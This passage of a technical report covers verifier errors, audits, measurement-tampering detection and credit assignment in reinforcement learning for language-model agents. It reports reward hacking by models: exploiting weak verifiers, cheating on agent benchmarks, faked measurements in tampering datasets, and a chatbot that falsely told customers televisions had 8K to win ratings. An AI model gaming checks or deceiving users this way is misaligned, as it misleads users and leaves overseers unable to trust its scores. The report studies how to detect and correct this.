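In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the shower's value only by standing in it, where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, it could ask someone whether showering is useful.

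They prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can get a reading of it from a state that the designers have made safe from corruption
- the agent can get readings of it from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt

If at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote over more than 2q readings of a state identifies its true reward. For example, if at most two states are corrupt and five give readings of the shower, at least three readings are right and agree with each other. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero over time.

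The theorem assumes that the agent can move between all states, and that a reading's accuracy depends on where the agent is, not on which state the reading describes. These assumptions fit a broken sensor but not a person who always misjudges showers, because the robot would hear the same mistake in every room. Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. The panels of language-model judges described earlier have the same weakness.

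### Choosing at random among high scores

When an agent has no such feedback, it can still limit the damage by optimising less. In quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues take from Taylor, the agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest observed reward.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most 10 of them corrupt, and the threshold is 0.9. In the easy environment described above, at least 100 states qualify. At worst, 10 of these are corrupt and worth nothing, while the other 90 are worth at least 0.9 each. The average true reward is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With the best threshold, the guarantee is (1 − √share of corrupt states)²:

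| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Other kinds of randomness don't give this protection. If a corrupt state looks best and many actions lead to it, an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will still spend most of its time there. Everitt and colleagues also define quantilisation for agents that cannot stay in one state, but they consider this version impractical because the agent would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

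The earlier "python" verifier illustrates the trade-off. Before training, 18% of the model's answers were right and another 10% were wrong but contained the word, so the verifier accepted 28%. A randomly chosen accepted answer is therefore right 64% of the time (18/28). That is much better than the untrained model's 18%, or the 0% that the model could fall to if trained on the verifier's reward. It is also much worse than a good verifier would allow, because exploits were already common among the accepted answers.

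### What a training record cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply this kind of argument to language models with pass/fail rewards. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer, so it errs only by accepting wrong ones. They imagine a monitor with access to everything the training run produces, including all questions, answers, verdicts, model parameters and gradients. None of this data depends on which accepted answers are actually right, so the record would be the same if all of them were.

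No monitor can therefore detect accepted errors from this record alone. The proofs also show that no adjustment to training based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing right answers. This limit also applies to penalties that keep the model close to its starting point. The proofs assume that any pattern of right and wrong answers is possible, but a developer may have knowledge that the record lacks. For example, a developer who knows that the model cannot run Python can tell that its claim to have done so is false.

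The reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the share of answers accepted rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 60%. Right answers then fall from 42% of the total to 32%. In a small simulated task, how accuracy changed depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, accuracy rose along with the reward. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

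Moya and colleagues reverse this decline with audits, which check whether accepted answers are right. Their method finds the direction that makes the audited errors less likely, removes any part of it that would change how fast acceptance grows, and adds the rest to the normal update. At the same acceptance rate, fewer wrong accepted answers means more right ones.

In a test of the method, Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, had to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

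Auditing only a quarter of the answers probably caused little loss partly because of the task. One trick, copying the hint, works on every question, so punishing it in some answers discourages it in all of them. If a model had many unrelated exploits, audits that missed one might not stop it. The audits in this experiment were also error-free, unlike human checks.

### Correcting a pass rate with an audit

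An audit can also correct a verifier's overall pass rate. Suppose a verifier passes 80% of 10,000 outputs, and a trusted check of 200 randomly chosen outputs gives these results:

| | Really right | Really wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Verifier rejects | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The verifier wrongly accepted 12% of the audited outputs and wrongly rejected 2%, so its pass rate is about 10 points too high:

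corrected estimate = 80% − (12% − 2%) = 70%

To find the margin of error, count each wrong acceptance as +1, each wrong rejection as −1 and everything else as 0. The variance of these numbers is 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13. The verifier's own verdicts have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but there are 10,000 of them, so they add very little:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.13/200 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 5 points

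If the team used only the audit, it would also estimate 70%, but with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.21/200) ≈ 6.4 points. It would need about 315 audits to match the precision of the combined estimate, so by using the verifier's biased verdicts, the team avoids more than a third of those audits.

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, without assuming anything about how the predictions were made. But a bad verifier can make the combined estimate less precise than the audit alone. If the verifier made 30 wrong acceptances and 30 wrong rejections in the 200 audits, the variance would be 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the verifier, which can be zero.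 In the original example, the best weight is about 0.74, which narrows the margin from 5.1 points to 4.8.

The same audit also gives the two standard error rates. The verifier accepted 24 of 60 wrong outputs, a false positive rate of 40%, and rejected 4 of 140 right ones, a false negative rate of 2.9%. J is therefore 0.57, and

(pass rate − false positive rate) / J = (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.57 = 0.70

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply to language-model judges. It is also the earlier backward correction, applied to an average instead of a single reward.

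All these estimates depend on a random sample. If the team audited only accepted outputs, it would find that 15% were wrong and estimate that 80% × 0.85 = 68% of all outputs were correct, because it would never see the wrongly rejected ones. A team can audit suspicious outputs more heavily, but it must then weight each result by the inverse of that output's chance of selection.

Random audits are good at estimating averages but poor at finding rare exploits. An exploit that appears in 1% of outputs has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 200, but one that appears in 0.1% of outputs has only an 18% chance.

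The trusted check must also measure what the designers want. Gupta and Joshi warn that a better judge corrects errors in the verifier but not errors in the specification.

### Why an old audit misleads

The correction applies only to the agent that produced the audited outputs. Suppose the agent in this example then learns an exploit. Its pass rate rises to 95%, and the verifier now wrongly accepts 40% of all outputs and no longer rejects any correct ones. The agent's true success rate has fallen to 55%, but subtracting the old 10-point correction gives 85%.

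*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy can vary between agents. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Mistral's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, where it may have been no better than guessing. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a similar gap, at 0.53 and 0.18. On mathematics questions, the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

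Correcting one model's score with error rates from another model's audit can rank the two models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers from models A and B, but accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's. If A is right 70% of the time and B 65%, the judge accepts 62% of A's answers and 66% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives the true 70% for A but (0.66 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 77% for B, which makes the worse model look 7 points better.

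Fiedler found such a reversal in the real data, with a confidence interval that excluded the true answer. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, sharing one audit between them gave worse comparisons than leaving the scores uncorrected. Each checkpoint in a training run is in effect a new model, so teams need fresh audits as training proceeds. How often they need them depends on how quickly the agent's behaviour changes.

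### Tests that need no trusted answer

Some tests of a verifier don't require knowing the right answer. If the verifier accepts one answer and rejects another that means the same thing, it has misjudged one of them. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and Xin used it in the audit of rewritten reference answers described earlier.

Deciding which differences a checker should ignore is the hard part. Adding a full stop never changes a mathematical answer, but whether a checker should accept boxed answers or answers with units depends on what it claims to handle. Xin therefore reported the results for those formats without calling them errors. Acceptance of boxed answers ranged from 0% to 75.1% across checkers, and acceptance of scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100%. Two papers can therefore report different accuracies for identical answers even if neither checker has a bug.

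Metamorphic tests miss any error that affects both versions equally. If the answer key is wrong, a checker can accept every rewording of the wrong answer and still pass.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends fuzzing the verifier (feeding it many generated outputs and looking for wrong verdicts) before training. This could reveal, for example, that a code checker accepts a printed message as proof that a program works. But Huang and colleagues' tests of trick answers showed that the weaknesses testers find are not always the ones a model later exploits.

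Isomorphic perturbation testing, by Helff and colleagues, renames the objects in a task and checks whether the model's original answer still works. An answer such as "train0 goes east" fails once train0 is renamed t1, while a rule about red cars still works. The test needs only the model's output, so outsiders can use it on models whose weights and reasoning are private. A similar test would have caught the disk-monitoring script that read each disk's health from its file name.

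Renaming detects only lists that depend on names. A model could instead list each eastbound train's particular mix of colours and lengths, and that answer would still pass after the renaming.

The choice of tasks and when models are tested also matter. Only about 40 of the nearly 500 lists the researchers found were in the easier half of their tasks, so a test on easy tasks would have missed most of them. OLMo-3 32B produced no lists, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same training for longer, did. A clean result can therefore become out of date with further training, just as an audit can.

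### When several measurements agree and are wrong

Overseers often use several measurements, hoping that an agent cannot fool all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where this fails. In one dataset, short Python programs simulate a robber and a protector acting on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In some programs the robber takes the diamond, but other steps leave a hard rock behind and fake the shine and description readings.

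Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they can all be positive even when they are wrong. A detector has to separate real successes from fake ones in the untrusted part without true labels for that part. The trusted part serves much the same purpose as Everitt and colleagues' safe states, but the detector must generalize from easy cases to harder ones.

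One technique uses failed tampering attempts, which fool only some of the measurements. The resulting disagreement marks an example as suspicious. The researchers trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to recognise these examples, then used it to look for similar signs in examples where all the measurements agreed.

| Dataset | What the detector must judge | Result |
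|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will an AI's plan really earn the profit, or just deceive the auditor? | The disagreement technique did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition, judging by later edits to it? | The disagreement technique beat the baselines, but fell well short of a detector trained on true labels |
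| Function correctness | Is a program right, given that it passes its tests? | Simple baselines did better than the new techniques, and none did well |

The results were worst on function correctness, the dataset that Roger and colleagues consider closest to a problem developers will soon face. This is partly because the 2-billion-parameter model they used for it was poor at judging programs even when trained on the true labels. The dataset also contains no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence. The researchers built the fake successes in all four datasets themselves, so the results do not show how well detectors would work against an agent that had learned to tamper.

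Later work uses models that do learn to cheat. Countdown-Code, a 2026 test environment by Khalifa and colleagues, scores the proxy reward and the true reward separately. Moya and colleagues cite its finding that reinforcement learning can amplify reward hacking that a model learned in earlier fine-tuning.

### What audits of benchmarks have found

Benchmarks use the same kinds of tests and answer keys as training does, and audits of them have found many errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI examined 138 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because of how the 138 were chosen, the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 tasks. Auditing failures is also a poor way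 to find tests that accept wrong solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

Its intended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, also needed the extensive repairs described earlier. Mathematics benchmarks contain errors too. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Xin cites an audit in which automated tools flagged 4,833 possible faults across five benchmarks for computer-checked proofs.

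Cheating by the model is a different problem, because auditors can detect it and still disagree about how to score it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust. Running the same tasks more often would not close such a gap, because it comes from a choice about what counts as success.

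## How do agents learn from rewards that come late?

Even an accurate score is hard to learn from if it comes late, for two separate reasons. First, an agent that gets a single reward at the end of a long task has to work out which of its earlier actions earned it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it exists even if the reward arrives the moment the task ends. Second, even if every action gets its own score, that score may arrive after the agent has taken other actions or after further training has changed the agent.

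### Carrying a reward back through 50 steps

Suppose an agent finishes a household chore in 50 steps and gets a single reward of 1 after the last step. The agent keeps an estimate of each step's value, which is the reward it can still expect from that step on. All the estimates start at 0.

The Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends and then moves each estimate towards the return, the sum of all the rewards that followed. Every step here has a return of 1, so all 50 estimates rise after one episode. However, a return includes all later rewards, many of them unrelated to the step, which can make it noisy. If each step also brought a random reward with a standard deviation of 1, the return from the first step would have a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.

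Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton described in 1988, updates the estimate after every step:

new value = old value + a × (reward + value of next step − old value)

Here a is the learning rate. On the first pass through the task, only step 50's estimate rises, because that estimate was still 0 when the agent updated step 49. On the second pass step 49's estimate rises too, and so on, so the first step's estimate stays at 0 until the 50th pass. With a learning rate of 0.1, it then rises by only 0.1⁵⁰, and it needs about 500 passes to reach half its correct value.

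Eligibility traces speed this up. Each step leaves a trace that is multiplied by a factor λ (lambda) at every later step. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the agent updates all earlier steps at once, each in proportion to its remaining trace. With λ = 0.95, the first step's trace is 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.08 when the final reward arrives, so it gets about 8% of the update the last step gets.

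| λ | Share reaching step 1 | Share reaching step 25 | Share reaching step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step updates) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 7% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 28% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 1 (Monte Carlo) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of λ trades bias against variance. With a low λ, the agent relies on its own estimates. If the second step's value is 3 too high, the first step's target is also 3 too high, and repeating the first step won't help until the second step's value is corrected. With a high λ, the agent relies on the rewards that followed, which are right on average but vary a lot. PPO usually calculates its advantages with a similar mixture of estimates and rewards.

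*RUDDER* (2018) instead moves the reward itself to earlier steps, an approach called return redistribution. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), RUDDER trains a network to predict the return as it reads the episode in order, then divides the predicted return among the steps. For example, if the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the agent finds the mug it was looking for, that step gets a reward of 0.5. Later methods simplified the division. One gives every step an equal share, and another fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return.

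None of these methods corrects a wrong reward. If an agent passes a faulty test by exploiting it, return redistribution will give the exploit most of the credit.

### Why GRPO credits every step equally

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. Agents typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns per task, and in one software repair setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so if an agent makes a fatal mistake at turn 3 and then acts sensibly for 60 turns, training discourages the sensible actions as much as the mistake.

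This uniform credit is noisy but unbiased. Suppose only one of 50 steps affects the outcome. The other 49 get positive and negative advantages unrelated to what the agent did at those steps, so their contributions to the update average out over many episodes, like the reward errors that did not depend on the answer, but add noise in any single episode. If all 50 contributions are independent and about equally large, the update has about 50 times the variance it would have if only the decisive step got credit, so the agent needs roughly 50 times as many episodes for an equally precise update.

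*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points to a second weakness in GRPO, which compares every step with the average reward for the whole task. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time overall, but 90% of the time once it has found the mug. Every action after that point, even a useless one, gets an advantage of 0.4 on average (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). This too adds variance without bias, because the 0.4 is the same for all actions available at that point.

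A critic that predicts the reward from each situation should help with both problems if its predictions are good. Tan and colleagues quote results for ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, which suggest that the benefit depends on the model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO with a critic completed 80.4% of tasks, and GRPO, which has no critic, completed 77.6%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO completed 54.4% and GRPO 72.8%.

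### Crediting single steps

Recent methods for language-model agents add a step-level advantage to GRPO's episode-level one without training a critic. They get the step-level information from different sources.

GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025) finds steps where several attempts at the same task reached an identical observation. For example, if three attempts all reached the same closed fridge, it compares the discounted rewards that followed each attempt's next action. It then multiplies the result by a fixed weight and adds it to the episode-level advantage.

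Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses hindsight. In theory, the credit for an action depends on the ratio

probability of the action, given how the episode ended / probability of the action when the agent chose it

HCAPO scales an action's credit by how much more likely the action looks once the success is known. If it looks twice as likely, the action was probably important, and its credit doubles. To estimate how likely each action looks given the success, HCAPO puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and has the model score its own earlier actions. It then divides each score by the average score over the whole episode, which serves as the estimate of how likely the action looks without knowing the outcome.

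That shortcut changes what the ratio measures. Suppose the average hindsight score is 0.8. A routine action that scored 0.95 both with and without knowledge of the outcome should have a ratio of 1, but gets 0.95/0.8 = 1.19. An action whose score rose from 0.3 to 0.6 once the outcome was known should have a ratio of 2, but gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The method can therefore favour predictable actions over decisive ones. Tan and colleagues limit this bias by ignoring negative hindsight signals in successful episodes and by keeping GRPO's ordinary advantage in the total.

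*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which keeps GiGPO's two advantages but changes their weights from step to step:

- surprise = how improbable the agent's response was, relative to the average for that episode
- step weight = 0.5 + 0.25 × surprise, up to a maximum of 1
- advantage = (1 − step weight) × episode advantage + step weight × step advantage

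Suppose an episode succeeded with an advantage of +1, but one step did worse than its alternatives, with a step advantage of −0.6. If the response was of average surprise, the step weight is 0.75 and the total is 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.2, so training discourages the step even though the episode succeeded. If its surprise was only 0.4, the weight is 0.6 and the total is +0.04. The weight rises with surprise on the reasoning that an improbable response usually marks a point where the agent could have done several different things, and the choice is more likely to matter there.

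The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, as quoted by Tan and colleagues | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
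| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

All three step-level methods beat GRPO by a wide margin, but the differences among them are less certain. The GRPO and GiGPO figures come from Feng and colleagues' paper, not from new runs. The GACA paper, which quotes the strongest published version of each competing method, gives GiGPO 75.2% on WebShop with the larger model, which is higher than HCAPO's 73.8%.

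GACA's own control experiments on the smaller model show how much can change between papers:

| Credit used in training | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Episode-level only | 85.9% |
| Step-level only | 84.6% |
| Fixed mixture, half of each | 93.1% |
| Fixed mixture, 75% step-level | 92.4% |
| Adaptive weights, about 75% step-level on average | 96.9% |
| The same adaptive weights, shuffled among steps | 88.5% |

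Episode-level credit alone reached 85.9%, compared with the 72.8% quoted for GRPO, which uses the same kind of credit. More than half of GACA's 24-point lead over GRPO therefore has a cause other than how it assigns credit, such as longer training or different settings. In this table, mixing the two kinds of credit clearly beat using either alone.

The evidence for adapting the weights is weaker. Most of the adaptive weights lie between 0.62 and 0.90, so shuffling them should give something close to a fixed 75% mixture with a little noise. But the shuffled version scored 3.9 points lower than that mixture. If this gap is mostly variation between training runs, the adaptive method's 3.8-point lead over the best fixed mixture could be too. The researchers repeated the evaluation three times but trained only one model of each size with the adaptive weights on ALFWorld. They also chose the highest-scoring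 of about 60 checkpoints, although this added little, since the final one scored 96.1%.

### When step-level scores add noise

GiGPO did much worse in a later comparison on search tasks. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions that need many searches and tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, and GAIA, which uses the open web. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

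| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B | GAIA, Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.6 | 10.8 | 23.4 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 | 34.3 |
| GiGPO | 26.1 | 38.2 | 13.3 |
| SUPO (agent summarises its progress, uniform credit) | 32.1 | 36.9 | 27.2 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 | 39.2 |

On GAIA, the model did worse after GiGPO training than before it. One possible reason is how GiGPO compares small groups. If only two attempts share an observation, standardising their returns always gives +1 and −1, however small the difference. Suppose both attempts succeed, one after 10 more steps and the other after 11, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95. Their returns are 0.60 and 0.57, but their step advantages are as far apart as those of a success and a failure. This would push an agent to finish quickly. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8-billion-parameter model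 trained with GiGPO took 6.7 turns per question, compared with 10.8 for GRPO, and never opened any document the benchmark lists as relevant.

Agents can also receive identical observations in different situations. For example, two agents may be standing at the same locked door, but only one picked up the key earlier. The comparison then credits the next action with a success that the key made possible.

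Zhang shows that more data cannot always fix this. Suppose a website has two hidden versions, A and B, which are equally common. An agent always clicks "left" in version A and "right" in version B, and always succeeds, but the log doesn't record the version. "Left" might work in both versions and "right" only in B, which would make "left" the better action overall, or "right" might work in both and "left" only in A. The logs would be identical in either case, so collecting more of them wouldn't help determine which action deserves more credit. The reliable test is to restore the same situation, try both actions and continue each attempt in the same way. This takes a lot of computation. Running eight continuations from each of 50 steps takes about as much as running 200 full episodes, because the average continuation covers half the task. The test is also often impossible for agents, because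 loading a saved transcript does not restore a website or unsend an email.

Developers can instead have a judge, or a model trained for the purpose, score each step. Zhang classes such scores as proxies until someone has checked them against real continuations. Scoring each step also gives an agent more chances to exploit an error. If the judge awards 0.02 too much to any step that looks like progress, 50 unnecessary steps earn as much as finishing the task. As a safeguard, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999 to reward only the change in an estimate of progress. An agent that moves from 0.4 to 0.6 and back then gains 0.2 and loses 0.2, so it earns nothing overall.

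*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, notes that developers increasingly use step-level measures both to train agents and to evaluate them. It warns that training and evaluation may then rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If both reward an agent for opening many documents, the evaluation will not show when opening more has stopped helping.

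Self-Credit checks its step-level signal against outcomes. When the agent's context fills up, the agent writes a summary that cites the earlier turns it considers important. In successful episodes, cited turns get extra credit. The method then compares similar turns across all attempts at the same question:

- if at least two successful attempts and no failed one cite the turn, its extra credit increases
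- if both successful and failed attempts cite it, the extra credit disappears
- if at least two failed attempts and no successful one cite it, its penalty can increase

Without these comparisons, the smaller model scored 28.9%, slightly below the 32.1% of SUPO, which uses summaries but no step-level credit. The agent's own judgments of which turns mattered were therefore not enough to help it. The gap with SUPO amounts to fewer than three of the test's 83 questions, but adding the comparisons raised the score by 11.7 points.

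### Acting before the feedback arrives

In the second problem, the agent can match each score to its action but has to keep acting before the score arrives. An advertising system, for instance, must choose thousands more adverts before it can record whether someone clicked on the first.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, analysed this for agents that choose repeatedly from the same options. They measure regret, which here means the reward lost compared with always choosing the single best option. Let D be the largest number of scores outstanding at once. The cost of the delay depends on the environment:

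- random environment, where each option's rewards follow a fixed distribution: regret is at most the ordinary bound plus an amount proportional to D
- adversarial environment, where rewards may change in the worst possible way: regret is at most (1 + D) times the ordinary bound for n/(1 + D) rounds, where n is the total number of rounds

For example, suppose an algorithm's regret without delay is at most √n, which is 100 over 10,000 rounds, and every score arrives D = 99 rounds late. In a random environment, the delay adds a fixed amount of regret on the order of 99. In an adversarial one, it multiplies the bound by √(1 + D) = 10, giving 100 × √(10,000/100) = 1,000.

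The difference arises because an old score in a random environment is as informative as a new one. The agent makes some poorly informed choices while it waits, but loses nothing else. In an adversarial environment, the best option may have changed by the time the score arrives. Joulani and colleagues' method runs several copies of an ordinary algorithm and reuses each copy only after the score for its last choice has arrived. In the example, it needs 100 copies that each make 100 choices and have a regret of at most 10, so the total regret is at most 1,000. They do not know whether a better method exists when the agent sees only the rewards of the options it chose. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) extends this work to agents that move between states.

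Irregular delays slow learning somewhat more. If delays vary at random around an average of 99, the expected peak number of outstanding scores is at most about 179 under Joulani and colleagues' formula. The adversarial result also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the agent's choice. This assumption can fail for a coding agent if its good changes pass review within a day while its bad ones cause failures weeks later. Until those failures appear, the bad changes may look as good as the rest.

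A harder version of the problem delays the agent's view of the world as well as its reward. Suppose the operator of a remote robot sees its position five steps late. The old position is not enough to choose the next move, because the robot has since carried out five more commands. The standard solution for a fixed delay is to add the pending commands to the state:

state = last observed position + all commands sent since then

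This restores the usual conditions for reinforcement learning, but the number of states grows quickly. With 100 positions and 4 commands, a delay of five steps gives 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 states, and a delay of ten gives about 105 million. If only the reward is late, the agent can act on its current position and only needs to record which action each reward belongs to. A language-model agent usually has its recent commands in its context, so it needs no separate list of them.

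### Training on stale data

Large training runs also create delays. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating answers while others update the model, so no machine has to wait. By the time an answer reaches the trainer, the model may have changed several times. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that one batch can mix answers from several older versions of the model.

The policy-gradient formula averages over answers from the current model, so answers from an older model need a correction. The usual one multiplies each answer's weight by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. An answer whose probability has risen from 10% to 30% counts three times as much. For long answers, these ratios can become extreme. If every token in a 2,000-token answer has become 0.1% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.001²⁰⁰⁰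 ≈ 7.4. GRPO avoids such extreme ratios by using a clipped ratio for each token, but this makes the correction only approximate.

A delay of a few model versions seems to do little harm. *DORA* (2026) describes a training system that uses answers from models up to three versions old. Fresh answers were right 58.9% of the time, and answers one version old 55.6%. Much of this gap probably comes from length, because long answers are more likely to be unfinished when the model is updated, and they tend to belong to harder questions. The median stale answer had 1,495 tokens and the median fresh one 1,015. *DORA* found no gap between answers to questions of similar difficulty, but it measured difficulty by pass rate, which made similar pass rates likely from the start. Better evidence is that the model improved by only 0.113 percentage points per step, so answers three versions old should be only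 about 0.34 points worse. These figures measure the quality of the answers, not their effect on the trained model.

Longer delays affect the trained model. In *GAC* (2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 53.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks when it trained on fresh answers. With a staleness of 16, existing methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower, while the paper's method, which stabilises the gradients, reached 53.7%. With a staleness of 32, training with ordinary GRPO collapsed.

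A developer can limit staleness, but *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes how a tight limit makes machines wait for one another and a loose one lets data grow old. The paper separates the time spent writing an answer from the time the answer then waits in a queue. It also warns of a bias towards shorter, easier examples. *DORA*'s figures suggest this could happen because a system that discards answers above a certain age will mostly lose long answers to hard questions.

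### Human feedback that lands on the wrong action

People give feedback late too, and an agent that assumes the feedback is immediate will credit the wrong action. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues studied this in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), using a simulated trainer in an 8 × 8 maze. The trainer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The feedback arrived immediately in 30% of cases, one step late in 60% and two steps late in 10%.

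An agent that applies each reaction to its latest action is therefore right only 30% of the time. If the quality of one action doesn't predict the quality of the next, the misplaced feedback is random noise and J is 0.3, so the agent learns in the right direction, but slowly. The result is worse if the agent alternates between steps forward and steps back. The 60% of feedback that arrives one step late then rewards steps back and penalises steps forward. The 40% that arrives on time or two steps late has the right sign, so J is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the agent learns in the wrong direction.

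In maze experiments by Arakawa and colleagues, adding a trainer's feedback to the ordinary reward made a deep Q-learning agent learn faster when the feedback came without delay. When the feedback was delayed, the agent did about as well as one that received none, so the delay cancelled the benefit without clearly doing harm. This result is milder than their statement that ignored delays could have "totally 'negative' effects" on learning.

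Their method, DQN-TAMER, applies each reaction to the last few actions instead of only the latest. The action the trainer was reacting to is then always among them, and the errors from crediting or blaming nearby actions partly average out. The agent also learns separate estimates of the trainer's reaction and the task's own reward, and gradually reduces the weight of the first. DQN-TAMER performed best in the maze and in a simulated taxi task, averaged over 30 runs, even though it assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. Because it also learned from the task's reward, it kept improving after the trainer left. The delays were short enough that spreading a reaction over three actions was reasonable. Spreading a customer's complaint over a month of actions would leave almost no signal.

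### Judging answers by their outcomes

Feedback can also come too early. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of the conversation does not yet know how the advice will turn out, so the rating depends on their prediction, which the chatbot can influence.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated customers who asked a chatbot which of three products to buy. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customers had to ask. The researchers scored the result as follows:

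- no purchase: 0
- a product that lacks the feature the customer needs: −1
- a suitable product: the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

They first trained Llama-2-7B on ratings that a larger language model, acting as the customer, gave right after each conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily during training, while the true score fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions available had it, when none did. An honest answer would have led to no purchase and a score of 0, but the false claim led to a happy customer and a score of −1. The error in the ratings is systematic, in the sense used throughout this report, because the chatbot can cause it by sounding optimistic.

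The obvious remedy is to wait for the real outcome. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day, its misleading answers lose customers an average of 0.2 points per conversation, and outcomes take 30 days to arrive. Training on immediate ratings loses 200 points a day for as long as the chatbot runs. Waiting loses at most 6,000 points in total, which is what training on immediate ratings loses in its first 30 days. This matches Joulani and colleagues' result that in a stable environment a delay adds a limited total loss, whereas a bias adds to the loss on every round.

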